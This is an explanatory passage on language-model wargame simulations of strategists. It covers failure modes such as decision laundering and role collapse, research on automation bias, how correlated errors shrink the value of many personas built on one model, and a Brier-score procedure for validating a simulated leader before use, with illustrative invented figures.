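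Both sides could be right. Researchers might have a model play 200 variations of a crisis and find ten changes that strongly affect its decisions. This would teach them something about the model, as the critics say, but it would also give them a manageable number of hypotheses to test with people. They might discard a change that matters to people but not to the model, such as a public insult to a leader, so they should also test some of the changes that had no effect on the model. *AI Arms and Influence* defends simulation on a similar condition, calling it a powerful tool if researchers can establish where models do and do not imitate human strategic reasoning.

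### Five failure modes and a safety case

Matlin and his co-author Mark Riedl make the most demanding proposal for controlling these games. They argue that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions, and "auditable" means that outsiders can check the evidence. Regulators in fields such as nuclear power rely on safety cases.

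Matlin and Riedl identify five failure modes, which findings from other researchers can illustrate.

The first is decision laundering, in which a choice somebody has already made is presented as independent advice. In the simulated hospital, changing the persona was enough to move the chair from almost never ordering immediate surgery to almost always ordering it. Anyone who wanted a particular recommendation could have chosen the persona that produced it and then cited the simulation as support.

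Adjudication opacity means that nobody can tell why the umpire ruled as it did. A language model can act as umpire, as GPT-3.5 did for Rivera and colleagues. If the model writes that a blockade has failed, players may have no rule to check the decision against.

Role collapse occurs when simulated characters stop behaving differently from one another. In the clearest example, a wargame, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between teams of pacifists and teams of sociopaths.

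Escalation-through-adjudication occurs when the umpire's rulings make a conflict worse than the players' own moves would have, much as the random accidents did in Payne's games.

Finally, a simulated strategist can lack strategic imagination and omit moves that a real actor might make. In Wolfe's game, the experts on Russia noticed the absence of the aggressive flyovers and theatrical displays of force that they associated with Moscow. At one point, the AI instead proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which did not seem to serve any Russian aim.

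Matlin and Riedl argue that ordinary benchmarks can't establish the safety of AI agents that influence decisions. For now, they would stress-test these agents with open-ended wargames, which can expose an agent's failures but can't prove that it is safe. *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper they wrote with eight others, was less cautious. It said that language models were rapidly approaching human experts' ability in strategic planning and would one day surpass it. The two positions are compatible because people will rely more on models as they become more capable, which makes the remaining errors more dangerous.

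An error in a widely used model can recur in every game that uses it, whereas human players differ from game to game. This is a reason to require a safety case for simulated strategists even though governments have long used human wargames without one, despite the flaws that League and Dawson describe. The case for strict auditing is strong when a government wants to act on a predicted decision, but much weaker when a staff officer asks for ten objections to a draft plan and discards nine. A rule that treated both uses the same would probably discourage the safer one or be ignored.

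### How people weigh machine advice

The danger from a flawed simulation depends on how readily people follow it. Psychologists use "automation bias" for relying too much on a machine's advice and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting it without good reason. Both can lead to deaths. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In 2003, over-reliance on automated settings contributed to two accidents with Patriot missiles that killed three people.

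In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. Each participant made an initial identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

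In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same experiment to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was closer to what its reliability justified. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it.

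Timing is another possible explanation. The cadets took part in May 2025, while Horowitz and Kahn had reported the public's results by June 2023. Many people became familiar with AI between those dates, and the earlier study found that familiarity matters. The cadets were also volunteers, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey.

It is unclear whether anyone has run a similar experiment with serving national security officials and strategic advice. Cadets are at the start of their careers, and identifying an aircraft has a correct answer. Officials would have fewer chances to learn when to distrust the adviser, because nobody can look up whether a recommendation to blockade Cuba is correct. A useful experiment would give officials the same written advice and attribute it at random to a colleague, a language model or a simulated Eisenhower, so that any difference in how often they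 followed it would come from the label.

People will not necessarily use better simulations more sensibly. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people made significantly more automation errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A simulated adversary that correctly predicts 50 routine decisions may therefore leave its users less alert to an error about a later, more serious one, such as a decision to invade.

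### Ten personas are not ten advisers

Consulting ten simulated strategists, such as Eisenhower and Kissinger, may offer little protection against the mistakes of one if they all run on the same model. They share that model's training and tendencies, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. A panel works well when its advisers make independent errors, because some will guess too high and others too low.

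Suppose each of n advisers estimates a number, such as the chance that a blockade will succeed. The errors of each have a variance of σ², and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of r. The error of the average then has a variance of

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With m independent advisers, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers who would be as accurate as the panel:

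m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.6, ten advisers count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. The 0.6 is only an assumption for illustration, since nobody appears to have measured the correlation for a panel of simulated strategists. The table shows how much depends on it:

| Correlation between errors | 3 advisers count as | 10 advisers count as | 100 advisers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
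| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The figure can't exceed 1/r, however many advisers there are. Two advisers whose errors correlate at 0.2 are therefore worth as much as an unlimited number whose errors correlate at 0.6. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every persona overestimates the success of blockades by 20 points on average, the panel will too.

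Unanimity among simulated advisers is especially misleading. If ten independent advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and all say yes, the odds that yes is correct are (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, assuming yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the ten always give the same answer because they run on the same model, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. In Shao's experiment, copies of one reasoning model usually agreed on a logic puzzle even when they couldn't read one another's messages, which suggests this is a real concern.

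Using models from different companies should help, but probably less than users would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a dataset of 349 models, every pair agreed more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. If that pattern holds for strategic advice, panels of different models may become less diverse as the models improve.

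Before relying on a panel, a user can measure how correlated its personas' errors are. Each persona estimates several dozen quantities whose true values will soon be known, such as how many ships will join an exercise. The user then subtracts the true values from the estimates to get the errors, and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair of personas. The user should put the estimates on a common scale first, or one question with very large numbers will dominate the result. Including a human expert in the same test would show how much more an independent view contributes than an eleventh persona.

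### Validating a simulation before use

The right test for a simulated strategist depends on how it will be used. If it will give counsel, experienced officers can rate its advice without knowing whether it came from the persona, the same model without a persona, or a colleague. If it will suggest options and objections, the staff can count the suggestions they accepted that were not already on their own list. If it will predict a real person's decisions, testing it requires a much longer procedure.

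Testing a simulated strategist starts with decisions by the real person that the model has not seen. These should come after the end of the model's training data and after everything in the prompt. Leaders rarely decide whether to go to war, but they often make smaller decisions, such as whether to expel diplomats or answer one military exercise with another. Strategists who cooperate can also respond to invented crises, some of them twice to check their consistency. The researchers should choose the decisions, the scoring method and the pass mark before the first run, because they can't test a prompt on a decision they have already adjusted it to fit.

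The main input should be the person's own record, because such records improved the simulations of finance chiefs far more than profiles did. For a strategist, each entry could describe a past situation, the available options, and what the person knew and chose.

For each held-out decision, the simulation gives a probability p that the person will take a particular action. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the person took the action and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers should score the same model without a persona, a simple rule that the leader will probably continue the present policy, and a human analyst with the same file. Some invented results show why each comparison matters:

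| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without a persona | 0.21 |
| Present policy will probably continue | 0.19 |
| Simulation with the person's record | 0.17 |
| Human analyst | 0.16 |
| Average of simulation and analyst | 0.14 |

Adding the persona and record improves on the model alone, but half of that improvement is needed just to match the simple rule. The simulation is slightly less accurate than the analyst, yet the average of their forecasts beats both. The average's score equals the mean of the two scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between the forecasts. A less accurate simulation can therefore still improve on the analyst's forecasts if it makes different errors, but not if it copies the analyst's views.

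Small differences like these take many decisions to confirm. If the gap between the simulation's score and the simple rule's score typically varies by 0.15 from one decision to the next, the researchers would need about 225 decisions to detect an average gap of 0.02 with reasonable confidence. Few leaders have that many decisions on record. The alternative is to test the same method on dozens of officers or officials whose decisions are well documented, and to treat its forecasts for a new leader as less certain than those results suggest.

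Next, the researchers should reword each scenario in several ways without changing its meaning. If rewording typically moves the forecast by 20 points and replacing the target leader with another moves it by only 10, the forecast depends more on the wording than on the leader.

The last test swaps the names on two leaders' records. In this invented example, the figures are the share of runs in which the simulated leader uses force:

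| Name in the prompt | Bold leader's record | Cautious leader's record |
|---|---|---|
| Bold leader | 40% | 35% |
| Cautious leader | 15% | 10% |

Changing the name moves the result by 25 points, while changing the record moves it by only 5, so the model is relying mostly on the leaders' reputations. It might predict them well as long as they act as their reputations suggest, but if the cautious leader started taking risks, new entries in his record would barely change the forecast.

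All these results apply to one version of one model. An agency that uses a simulated leader for years will eventually have to update the model. It should then repeat the tests with new decisions, since the old ones may be in the new model's training data.
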